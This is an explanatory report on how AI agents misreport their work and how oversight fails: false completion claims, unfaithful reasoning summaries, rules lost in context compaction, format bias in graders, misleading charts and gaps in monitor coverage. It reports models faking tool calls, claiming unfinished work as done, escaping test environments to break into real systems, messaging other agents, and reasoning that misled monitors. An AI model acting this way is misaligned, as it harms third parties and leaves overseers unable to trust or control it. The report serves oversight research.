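In *AgentSWE* (2026), where agents had to build other agents, the nine final reports unsupported by the records all claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure. If the mistakes were random, some reports would understate the agents' work, so something biases them toward claiming success. Readers can therefore trust an admission of failure more than a claim of success.

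Training could create that push without any plan to deceive. In April 2025, the research group Transluce investigated a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 and documented claims of actions the model had never taken. OpenAI later attributed o3's false claims to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. It reported reducing such claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, which came after that change, still misled the user in 94% of their incomplete runs, either through false claims or by omission. Some of o3's false claims had no visible purpose. It told one user that it had spent a weekend reading some documents when it had taken 36 seconds, which sounds more like imitating a human colleague than lying.

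A record of actions can also make an honest agent look dishonest. *Truthgate* (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, repositories whose tests contradicted each other, so that no honest solution could pass them all. Judged only by its actions, the model falsely reported success in nine of 12 runs, but in all nine its report disclosed that it had edited the contradictory test. In another 12 runs, the researchers put the tests off limits and told the model to say so if the tests could not all pass, and it reported the failure every time. When they removed the instruction to say so, it declared the work done in four of 12 runs, again with disclosure. The experiment is very small, but such an instruction is easy to add.

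Better evidence of deception would be a false claim that a model makes only when it expects no check, or reasoning in which the model plans the claim. Researchers can also look at a model's internal activity. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes internal signs of concealment during misbehavior even where the model's written reasoning showed none. The notes also record large reductions in misleading claims about the model's own actions.

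### Summaries of a model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but users often see only a shortened version of this text, or none of it. According to the news article *Openai o1 model research safety alignment*, OpenAI could read the raw reasoning of its o1 model but did not show it to users, largely to stop competitors from training on it.

Information can be lost at two stages before a summary of a model's reasoning reaches the user. First, the model may leave out of its written reasoning whatever determined its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers put a hint in the prompt and models frequently used it without mentioning it. Even an accurate summary of that reasoning would omit the hint. Second, the summarizer may drop or distort parts of the written reasoning, and outsiders can't measure how often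 this happens while a company withholds the original. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that internal reasoning may be more faithful than the output users see. If so, people who see only that output get a less reliable account than people who can read the internal reasoning.

A model's raw reasoning sometimes reflects its later behavior well, as Anthropic judged it did for Claude Opus 4.8. But Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the models best able to control what appears in their reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Monitors that read the raw reasoning avoid the summarizer's errors, but they still can't see what the model leaves out. A reasoning summary may help a user follow an answer, but it is poor evidence of how the model reached it.

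### Notes that an agent writes for later

An agent can work with only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches that limit, the agent's software typically has a model summarize the session so far, then replaces the original text with the summary. Developers call this *compaction*, and *Slipstream* (2026) describes it as a routine part of long tasks.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, show how a missing instruction turns into an action:

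1. A user asks an agent to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to".
2. The agent reads the emails, makes suggestions and deletes nothing.
3. The session grows past the limit. The model that writes the summary describes the job as deleting promotional and spam email, and leaves out the instruction to wait.
4. The user tells the agent to continue, and it deletes ten emails.

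Across 100 sessions, agents deleted nothing without approval before compaction, which replaced the full record with a summary, but they deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions afterward. In 75 sessions, the summary omitted the instruction to get approval. Agents made unapproved deletions in 28 of those sessions (37%), following the only instructions they still had, but in only two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction in the next message, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13.

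Reports can also pass on invented facts. In a session studied by Yang and colleagues, an agent added four items to a list of six pending tasks, reported that there were now 14, and left the wrong count in the project's status file. Any later agent would have started from 14 with no reason to recount. The agent corrected the count to ten when a user happened to ask how it had jumped. Agents also pass such claims to one another. Claude Opus 5 can hand parts of a job to helpers called subagents, and Smyth and colleagues note Anthropic's acknowledgment that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

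Estimates of how many instructions survive compaction vary widely. In the main experiments by Wang and colleagues, only 17% survived. The team had inserted each instruction into a very long text, which for ordinary chat consisted of well over a hundred unrelated conversations joined together. A summarizer could reasonably treat a request from the first conversation as finished. But even when instructions occurred naturally in coding tasks, no summarizer the team tested kept more than 29%.

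Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) got a much better result in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, where summaries kept 81% of 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what to build from the files it has already written, but a rule such as "don't touch the payment code" may exist only in the conversation.

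Losses accumulate because each new summary starts from the last one. On a programming benchmark with three rules against cheating, the models dropped about one rule at the first compaction and about two by the tenth, although the software explicitly instructed them to keep constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.7 of the three rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5. The scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed with the frequency of compaction, so a developer who watched only the scores would not have noticed the lost rules. Salle and colleagues also observed cheating, but it began before the first compaction, so lost rules did not explain it.

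Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested more directly whether a missing rule causes violations. Seven models each worked under nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. None broke a rule while it was still in view, but after compaction they broke rules in 30% of runs. In a sample of 81 compacted runs, the models never broke the rule in the 18 where it had survived, but did in 40% of the other 63. Chen then edited the summaries by hand for one model, GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when it was missing from the summary and never when it was restored.

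The choice of summarizer affected rule-breaking more than the choice of agent. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A company could therefore test an agent thoroughly and still have it break rules because a cheaper model writes the summaries. Chen's summaries were unusually short, which makes rules more likely to be lost. The rules at risk were those specific to an organization, since the models mostly kept to prohibitions they had learned in training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number.

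A fairly simple remedy is to store the user's rules separately and add them back after every compaction. Wang and colleagues kept over 90% of instructions this way, and in Chen's main tests it brought violations back to zero. The software still has to recognize which sentences are rules.

### Apple's notification summaries

Completion reports and agent notes go to someone who is following a task, but summaries can also reach people who have not asked about anything. In late 2024, Apple's iPhone software condensed several notifications from an app into one lock-screen alert under the app's own name.

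In December 2024, the feature merged 22 BBC notifications into a three-part headline that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", as NBC Connecticut reported. Mangione, the suspect in the killing of an insurance executive, had not shot himself. Willison (2024) recorded a second case, in which a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu became "Netanyahu arrested". He understood that a small model on the phone wrote the summaries, which would mean no editor could see them before they appeared.

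There is no reason to suspect that these errors were deliberate. They were damaging because readers took them for the BBC's own reporting. Notifications are also meant to save people from opening the article, so many readers would never have seen the correction.

The BBC complained in December, and Apple replied in January, promising an update to make the role of AI clearer, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Critics thought this was inadequate. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, called the feature a danger to the public's right to reliable information, Silicon Republic reported.

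On January 16, 2025, Apple suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps, calling them "temporarily unavailable". The feature stayed on for other apps, with changes. According to The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*, Apple put summaries in italics, warned users that they might contain mistakes, and let people turn them off from the lock screen. Readers can tell from the italics that a machine wrote a sentence, but not whether the sentence is wrong, so only the suspension dealt with false news.

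### Checking a summary against the record

Nobody can read every transcript. One run of the benchmarks that Salle and colleagues used can produce several hundred thousand tokens (words and word fragments), which is more than most novels contain. Without summaries, people would know less about what their agents did. The problem is how to check a summary against the full record without reading all of it.

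Some claims can be checked without judgment. OverclaimBench's software detects which files an agent opened by searching the tool results for each file's distinctive lines. A product could show the number of files opened beside the agent's own account. This works only for claims that leave such a simple trace, and it can't show whether the agent read the files it opened.

For other claims, a second model can compare the report with the transcript. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a checker that runs on GPT-6 Astra. It splits a report into claims, looks for evidence for each one and checks for the kinds of overstatement the team had found in real sessions. They compared it with the same model simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The counts here are calculated from the percentages they published.

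| Checker | Unfaithful claims caught, of 484 | Sound claims wrongly flagged, of 1,872 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with a plain request | 289 (60%) | 78 (4%) |
| FaithDetector | 421 (87%) | 42 (2%) |

In one case, an agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector detected the discrepancy, and the plain request did not. FaithDetector also raised some pedantic alarms, such as flagging that nobody had confirmed the existence of a file that an installation normally creates. The 87% may be somewhat too high, because the detector and the human annotators could have missed the same problems. Developers might be tempted to train agents against such a checker, but Yang and colleagues warn that this could teach the agents to evade it.

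The agent must not be able to tamper with the record itself. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of one incident that found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. In *Truthgate*, the host computer logged every change and reran the original tests on the finished code, so the result did not depend on anything the agent reported.

Agents could also write reports that are easier to check. In one of the SWE-chat sessions, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but the user's next attempt hung. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported the successful test, named the stand-in and added that startup in the real program "remains to be checked". They have not tested whether people would make better decisions with such reports.

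Even with a complete transcript, a reviewer cannot verify a claim about something that happens elsewhere. In *Bank-World* (2026), an agent told a customer that the bank's claim on a vehicle "has been released", when it had only asked another department to sign the release. An employee reviewed the message and approved the wording. The transcript showed that the agent had sent the request correctly, but the employee would have had to ask the department whether anyone had acted on it.

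## How formatting and charts sway people and automated graders

A bold heading or a chart can mislead a reader without containing a false statement, unlike a false completion report. Presentation sends no data and changes no files, except in the case of diagrams that contain links. It has an effect only when a reader forms a judgment and acts on that judgment. The reader is often a grader, a person or model that compares AI answers so that a developer can train or rank systems. If formatting sways the grader, the grade becomes a less reliable check on the written answer, and training can then spread the same formatting to every later user.

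### How a style becomes a habit

Developers commonly use *preference training* to teach chat models which answers people like:

1. A model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. A person or a grader model picks the better one.
3. The developer trains a *reward model* on many such choices. It gives each answer a score, and a larger gap between two scores means a more confident prediction about which answer would win.
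4. The developer adjusts the chat model so that its answers get higher scores.

The choices in the second step usually come without reasons. If answers with lists win more often, the reward model learns to score lists highly, whether the lists helped the reader or happened to appear in better answers. Adding a list is much easier than getting a difficult fact right, so the chat model learns to add lists first.

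Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, traced formatting bias from the graders to the finished model. For each feature, such as bold text, they made 200 pairs of answers that differed only in whether the feature was present. An unbiased grader would choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 90% of the time, links or emojis 87%, and a list 76%. In existing collections of votes, people also favored long answers, bold text and lists, though usually less strongly than GPT-4 did, and they did not favor emojis or links.

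The team then deleted every example with bold text or lists from the reward models' training data. Adding comparisons that favored lists, amounting to 0.7% of the data, raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. The same amount of data favoring bold text raised that preference from 57.5% to 88%. Chat models trained with these reward models used more bold text and lists than before. A chat model trained with the reward model that had seen no examples with bold text or lists also used more of both, so deleting the examples did not solve the problem.

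Training can teach a model to use formatting that sways graders without the model planning to deceive anyone, just as it can with false completion reports. There would be better evidence of intent if a model added headings and bold text mainly to answers it had identified as weak in its reasoning.

### A ranking model with a style term

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. Its ranking gives each model a strength and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths, a method called the Bradley–Terry model. On August 28, 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, published a version that also accounts for style. With a single style feature, it looks like this:

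P(A beats B) = sigmoid(q_A − q_B + w × s)

Here q_A and q_B are the quality of the two models, s is the style difference between their answers, and w is the weight voters give to style. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. For length, s is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. A difference of 20 tokens therefore makes s about 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only about 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520.

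Suppose two models are equally good, but A writes 600 tokens and B writes 200, so s is 400 / 800 = 0.5. If w is 0.8, an illustrative value, the probability that A wins is sigmoid(0.4), or about 60%. A ranking without the style term would have to attribute A's advantage to quality, giving it a lead of 0.4, or about 70 points on the scale of chess ratings. With the style term, the calculation can estimate w from all the votes on the site and attribute the advantage to length.

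In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied the method to length, headers, bold text and lists. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Length had a much larger effect than the Markdown features. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is observational. A long answer may win because it explains its reasoning well, in which case the style term removes credit that the model earned.

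LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emojis and emotional tone to the list of features, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a separate ranking that adjusts for length, Markdown and loading time.

Companies that care about rankings have a reason to train their models to win votes. In April 2025, LMArena announced that the version of Llama 4 on its site had been "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted by Willison). LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it changed its own rules. In this case the company, rather than the model, intended to please voters.

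### Format bias in newer graders

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five grader models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. Two people judged 30 of the pairs and chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5 chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The human sample is too small to establish how much people in general like Markdown, but people would have to like it far more than these two people did to match the graders at the top of that range.

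A preference for Markdown does little harm when two answers have identical content, but it could make a worse answer win. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* with 304 pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. They had a model add attractive formatting to the worse answer and strip it from the better one, while changing as little else as possible. They then counted the pairs that each grader had judged correctly before the change but got wrong after it.

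The share of correct verdicts that the formatting overturned ranged from 12% for Kimi K2 to 62% for Auto-J-13B, a model trained specifically for grading. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was 22%. Three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B were each right on 82.2% of the original pairs, but the formatting overturned 20%, 35% and 40% of their correct verdicts. A developer who compared only their accuracy on the original pairs would have missed this difference.

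*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on Chatbot Arena votes in which people preferred the shorter answer and that answer had no more formatting than the other. On average, the models agreed with the voters only 32.8% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. This figure doesn't measure their general accuracy, because the test deliberately included only cases where style pointed to the answer people had rejected. It does show that these reward models usually follow style when it conflicts with human preference.

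### When a preference for formatting is reasonable

Good formatting also helps readers. Numbered steps make instructions easier to follow, and a table makes sales figures easier to compare than a paragraph does. A grader that rewards such choices may be correctly predicting what people want.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, provide the best evidence for this reply. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. Reward models preferred the more structured version, usually one with a list, 89.5% of the time. Most people preferred it too, and the models disagreed with the majority on only about 15% of the pairs, so the 89.5% figure alone would make the bias look more severe than it was. For jargon and for vague claims, the models disagreed with the majority on over 50% of the pairs.

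The two people in Soumik's experiment were nearly indifferent to Markdown, which seems to conflict with this result. The two experiments used different questions, formatting and numbers of human judges, so they can't establish how much people like formatted answers. They also measured what people preferred, not what they understood, and a reader might like a list without learning more from it than from a paragraph.

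It seems fair to call a grader's preference for formatting a bias if it is clearly stronger than people's, or if it makes the grader reverse a correct verdict based on the content. The second standard is safer because formatting can sway people too. By that standard, every grader that Zhou and colleagues tested had some bias.

### Corrections and their side effects

A reward model that favors a false answer by a tiny margin can still cause training data to be mislabeled. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example with two answers about why leaves change color. The false answer was long, used bold text and invented an "autumn hormone", while the correct one was short and plain. A reward model called FsfairX scored the false answer at −3.0312 and the correct one at −3.0468, which gives the false answer a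 predicted win rate of 50.4%. When researchers use such scores to label training data, they often record only which answer scored higher, so the false answer would be labeled as better with no sign that the two were nearly tied.

The obvious correction is to subtract points for length. Shinoda and colleagues compared two versions of this correction with a method of their own. Their method finds the artificial neurons whose activity tracks length, bold text and similar features, and fixes that activity at typical values. The table gives FsfairX's accuracy on a benchmark that groups cases by which answer has the richer style.

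| Correction | Accuracy when the right answer has the richer style | Accuracy when the right answer is plainer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 50% |
| Fixed penalty for each character | 82% | 60% |
| Subtracting a statistical estimate of the effect of length | 60% | 80% |
| Fixing the style-related neurons | 89% | 49% |

The statistical correction mostly reversed the bias instead of removing it, and overall accuracy stayed at about 71%. Fixing the neurons avoided this trade-off, but it did not improve FsfairX's accuracy on plain answers, where improvement was needed. It raised a second reward model's accuracy on those answers by about two points.

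Developers of recent reward models have tried to discourage padding by choosing their training data carefully, but *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that some had overcorrected. The researchers had five reward models choose between correct and incorrect solutions to school math problems, with each correct solution in a short and a long version, averaging 171 and 477 words. An older model chose the correct solution much more often when it was long. Several newer ones chose it less often when it was long, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a wordy right one. Removing a direction that tracked length from each model's activations narrowed the gap in accuracy between long and short correct solutions in both kinds of model, without lowering accuracy on the short ones.

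Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward that penalized longer answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also began to express more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions, although its multiple-choice scores did not change. Neither problem appeared when they ran the same training without the length penalty.

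Tests on a fixed set of answers would have missed this, because the new habit appears only in what the model writes after training. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none had enough evidence to rule out such a substitution. They recommend that developers use the corrected reward to train a model or select answers, then measure length, confidence and flattery in the resulting answers, along with accuracy.

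A reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of internal values. *BiasReducer* changes those weights to reduce the effect of features such as length, formatting or flattery. It selects which features to target separately for each new dataset, without using data on which answers people preferred. On the votes where style and preference conflicted, average agreement rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is a large improvement but only about chance level.

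Liu and colleagues also used one of the corrected reward models to train two small chat models. Training raised Qwen3-4B's average answer length from 274 words to 331 with the original reward model, but only to 285 with the corrected one, which also produced slightly better answers. The other chat model's answers were equally good with either reward model. Both chat models gave less padded and less flattering answers when trained with the corrected version. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the answers, so the results depend on a model that may score formatting differently than human readers would.

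When the grader is a general chat model, developers can change its instructions instead. Soumik measured each grader's tilt, the share of pairs in which it chose Markdown minus the share in which it chose plain prose. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict reduced the tilt from 68 to 49 points in Claude Sonnet 4 and from 76 to 60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. A more elaborate procedure, which added scoring criteria and presented each pair in both orders, raised Claude's agreement with human votes from 58% to 69.5%. But it also raised Claude's tilt to 73 points, so better agreement with people doesn't prove that a grader has stopped rewarding format.

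### A true sentence beside a misleading chart

Suppose the sales report states that sales rose from $50 million to $52 million, and the company's records confirm it. Beside that sentence is a bar chart of the same two values, on an axis that starts at $49 million. The second bar is three times as tall as the first, so sales appear to have tripled.

The statistician Edward Tufte proposed a measure for this kind of distortion, the *lie factor*:

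lie factor = size of the effect in the picture / size of the effect in the data

The size of an effect is the change divided by the starting value. In the data it is (52 − 50) / 50, or 4%. In the picture it is (3 − 1) / 1, or 200%. The lie factor is 200 / 4 = 50, while an accurate chart would have a lie factor of 1.

For two bars, the lie factor depends only on the first value, v, and the point where the axis starts, b. The chart shows a change of (52 − 50) / (v − b), while the data change by (52 − 50) / v, so the ratio is v / (v − b). An axis that starts at 40 gives 50 / 10 = 5, and one that starts at zero gives 1. The distortion grows quickly as b approaches v.

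A check of the prose alone would miss the number 49. But if a program draws the chart from code, the start of the axis is in that code, and software could calculate the lie factor from it. A chart that begins in an unusually bad quarter can still have a lie factor of 1 and give a false impression of growth, because the author left out the earlier quarters. The measure can also raise false alarms with line charts, where readers look at the slope instead of the height. For example, a fever would be hard to see on a temperature chart whose axis started at zero.

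### Whether charts mislead people and models

*ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) tested misleading charts on 48 people in two groups. Both groups first answered questions about accurate charts and did about equally well. In the second round, one group continued with accurate charts while the other saw charts that a model had made misleading on request. The data in these charts remained correct, and a careful reader could still work out the right answer. The group with accurate charts answered 88.3% of questions correctly, compared with 71.9% for the group with misleading charts.

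People reading a real report might do better, since they often know what the figures should look like. They might also do worse, since nobody is testing them. The study used bar and line charts without surrounding text, so it does not show whether an accurate sentence beside the chart would have corrected the false impression.

The researchers also gave the charts to 19 models that can read images, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all did worse on the misleading versions. Average accuracy fell by 17 points on one dataset and by about 12 on two others. Three-dimensional effects were among the most harmful designs in all three datasets. Shortened axes like the one in the sales example caused only modest drops in two of the datasets. Odd color schemes had almost no effect.

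These drops probably overstate the effect on a randomly chosen question, because Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues kept questions that at least two of three earlier models had answered correctly with an accurate chart and incorrectly with a misleading one. They also found that applying misleading designs at random reduced one model's accuracy by 22.7 points, nearly as much as the 25.3 points from designs that a model had selected to deceive. This is worrying for everyday use, because a poorly designed chart can apparently mislead a model almost as much as one designed to deceive.

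There is little evidence on how often AI models draw misleading charts when they aren't asked to. *ChartAttack* doesn't measure this, because every misleading chart in its experiment was deliberate. An unrequested distortion would not show that a model intended to mislead, because charting software often fits a line chart's axis to the data by default, and the model may just leave that setting unchanged. Preference training could in principle make such distortions more common if graders liked dramatic charts, as they like bold text, but none of these experiments tested that.

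Results so far are discouraging for using image-reading models to check charts. *The Perils of Chart Deception* (2025) analyzed over 16,000 responses to 1,600 original and misleading charts and found that even advanced models were often misled when given no hint that something was wrong. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (2025) likewise found that models are vulnerable in much the same way as people. Both papers tested how well models read charts rather than whether they could find the flaw. A model that misreads a value might still notice a shortened axis if asked to look for one.

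*Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (2025) comes closer to testing detection, with more than 3,000 questions about 21 kinds of misleading design. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026) concludes from earlier work that language models are not yet strong at recognizing misleading charts. Much of this evidence comes from models that their makers have since replaced, and newer ones may do better.

Training can help, but it has a drawback similar to that of the length corrections. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on their collection, and its accuracy on charts from the same source rose from 42% to 52%. But its accuracy fell from 77% to 66% on accurate charts from that source, and from 94.5% to 71% on accurate charts from one of the other datasets. Most kinds of misleading chart in that other dataset also fooled the model more often than before.

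## What monitors read and what they miss

Oversight can fail because a monitor misjudges an output it reads or because it never receives the harmful output. Making the monitor more accurate reduces only the first kind of failure.

### Kinds of monitor

Monitors also differ in when they act. A monitor that receives an output before it takes effect can stop it, while one that reads the record afterward can only report what happened.

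| Monitor | What it reads | When it usually acts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the reply | The text meant for the user | Before or during display | Tool calls, which have usually run by then |
| Rule or model on tool calls | The proposed action and its details | Before the call runs | False statements in the reply, and requests that the browser sends by itself |
| Model on the transcript | Messages, tool calls and results | Usually after the session | Effects that happen elsewhere, such as a messaging app fetching a link preview |
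| Model on the reasoning | The agent's written reasoning, usually along with its actions | During the session or afterward | Anything the agent doesn't write down |
| Network log | Addresses contacted and amounts of data sent | After the request, sometimes within minutes | Harm that stays on the screen, and leaks that look like ordinary traffic |

Developers can separately choose what a monitor reads and when it acts. After Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company's offline monitors read whole transcripts, but only after the actions are over.

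A check on the reply can run before the user sees the text and still be too late to stop an earlier action. In the sales report example, the agent writes its closing summary after it has sent the email, so blocking the summary doesn't unsend the email.

Monitors that read reasoning often work by alerting a person. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags a concern. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If staff used both limits in full, the agent could keep working for an hour. That is long enough to send an email, though the break-in that prompted these rules took days.

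### The coverage calculation

*Coverage* is the share of harmful events that pass through channels a monitor reads. The share of all harmful events that the monitor catches is then:

share caught = coverage × catch rate

A monitor's catch rate is the share it flags of the events it could have detected. Suppose a company checks only replies. In the experiment by Lan and colleagues, the final text looked harmless in 95% of the successful leaks, so a reply checker could detect only the other 5%. If it catches 99% of those, it catches 0.05 × 0.99 = 4.95% of all leaks, or about 21 of the 423 in the experiment. A check on tool calls that caught only half the leaks would find about ten times as many, because every leak in that experiment went through a tool call.

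The 5% depends on several assumptions:

- The leaks resemble those in the experiment, which used one small model and one type of attack. If half of a company's leaks were image addresses written in the reply and the other half were silent tool calls, coverage would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 52.5%, and the same checker would catch about 52%.
- A reply that looks harmless contains no usable trace. A checker that compared the reply closely with the user's request might find something that Lan and colleagues did not count.
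- The checker raises no lucky false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless-looking replies, it would hit another 1.9% of the leaks, but it would flag clean sessions just as often, so those flags would tell nobody anything.
- All leaks matter equally, and detecting a leak counts as catching it even if the data has already gone. In the experiment the agent wrote its reply after sending the data, so the 5% is the share a checker would have recorded, not prevented.

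Coverage also depends on whether the monitor is running. If a company monitors half of its sessions, and leaks are equally common in the other half, every figure above falls by half. Researchers who test oversight against a model that might resist it conclude that a safety claim should list every channel through which the model can act.

### Whether oversight concentrates on the answer

Published safety tests tend to focus on text. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, write that foundation models are usually evaluated extensively at the prompt and the response for security, bias, hallucination and harmful content. Cartagena and Teixeira made a similar observation about tests of refusals. Both are descriptions of common practice by people in the field, which is weaker evidence than a count of benchmarks would be.

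When the largest developers monitor their own agents, they focus largely on material other than the primary answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was already monitoring the reasoning in many of its most advanced training runs, and in a "significant majority" of its internal use of coding agents, before July 2026. Its expanded monitors examine reasoning, tool actions and sequences of activity for signs of cheating, deception, sabotage or data theft. Anthropic also runs offline monitoring of its internal coding agents, and its classifier for Claude Code ignores the agent's prose.

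Both companies left a category of sessions out of their monitoring. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not run on that test. The models were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by July 11, but the alert that led OpenAI to discover the activity came on July 19, triggered by unusual requests involving login credentials.

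OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, about nine days earlier than the alert it actually received. This estimate relies on hindsight, because during the investigation the company improved its monitors' ability to detect this type of behavior. An earlier alert might not have been enough. In late May, one internal team had seen forbidden internet access and an agent leaving messages for other agents, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant those messages were.

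Anthropic had the same gap. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews afterward on only a sample of test transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, found three break-ins, the earliest from April. None of the victims Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed. The review missed a fourth break-in, from January, because its search left out some relevant transcripts.

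*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs of a security test. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. No one was looking for this behavior when the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, on July 28. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behavior had started on July 25. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so an agent that used only ordinary connections would probably not have triggered the alert.

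OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all training and testing in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. AISI is adding monitors that watch tests as they run.

### What reading the reasoning adds

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how much a monitor gains from reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. It used 13 evaluations with 24 environments. In some evaluations, researchers changed one thing, such as adding a hint to the prompt, and tested whether a monitor could tell that the change had influenced the model. Others tested whether a monitor could predict a property of the result, such as whether the model had cheated on a coding task.

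In almost every setting, monitors that read a model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that read only its actions and final answers. They also improved faster when given more computing power for their analysis. One exception was a test of whether models tell people what they want to hear, where the reasoning revealed very little.

The results were more mixed for the real break-ins. In its September assessment, Anthropic tested two existing monitors, the Claude Code classifier and an offline monitor, on the first three incidents. The classifier judges each proposed action, while the offline monitor normally reads the transcript with the reasoning included. The percentages are shares of the model's actions.

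| Model in the incident | Classifier on tool calls | Transcript monitor with reasoning | Transcript monitor without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Would have blocked 66% | Flagged about 1%; would probably have missed the incident | Flagged about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Would have blocked 55% | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Not reported |
| Internal research model | Would have blocked 7% | Would have flagged the incident | Would probably have missed the incident |

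Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated those statements as a sign that the activity was permitted. The internal research model's reasoning instead revealed the harm, because in it the model recognized that it had reached a real company. The model's commands looked like those of an ordinary security exercise, which Anthropic also gives as the likely explanation for the classifier's 7%.

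Running the transcript monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would apparently have flagged all three incidents, though it would also have produced more false alarms. Anthropic plans to make the monitor harder to mislead.

People can make the same mistake as the monitor. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude had believed the systems it attacked were part of the exercise. The company later reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. In September, it wrote that it should not have based such strong claims on Claude's statements alone. In the reruns, clearer evidence that the systems were real barely changed what Mythos 5 did until that evidence was unambiguous.

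Reasoning may also become less informative as models change. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that monitors can learn substantially less from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than from its predecessors'. Astra can also complete a much wider range of tasks without writing any reasoning than earlier models could. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, but still judges Argon's reasoning legible and informative.

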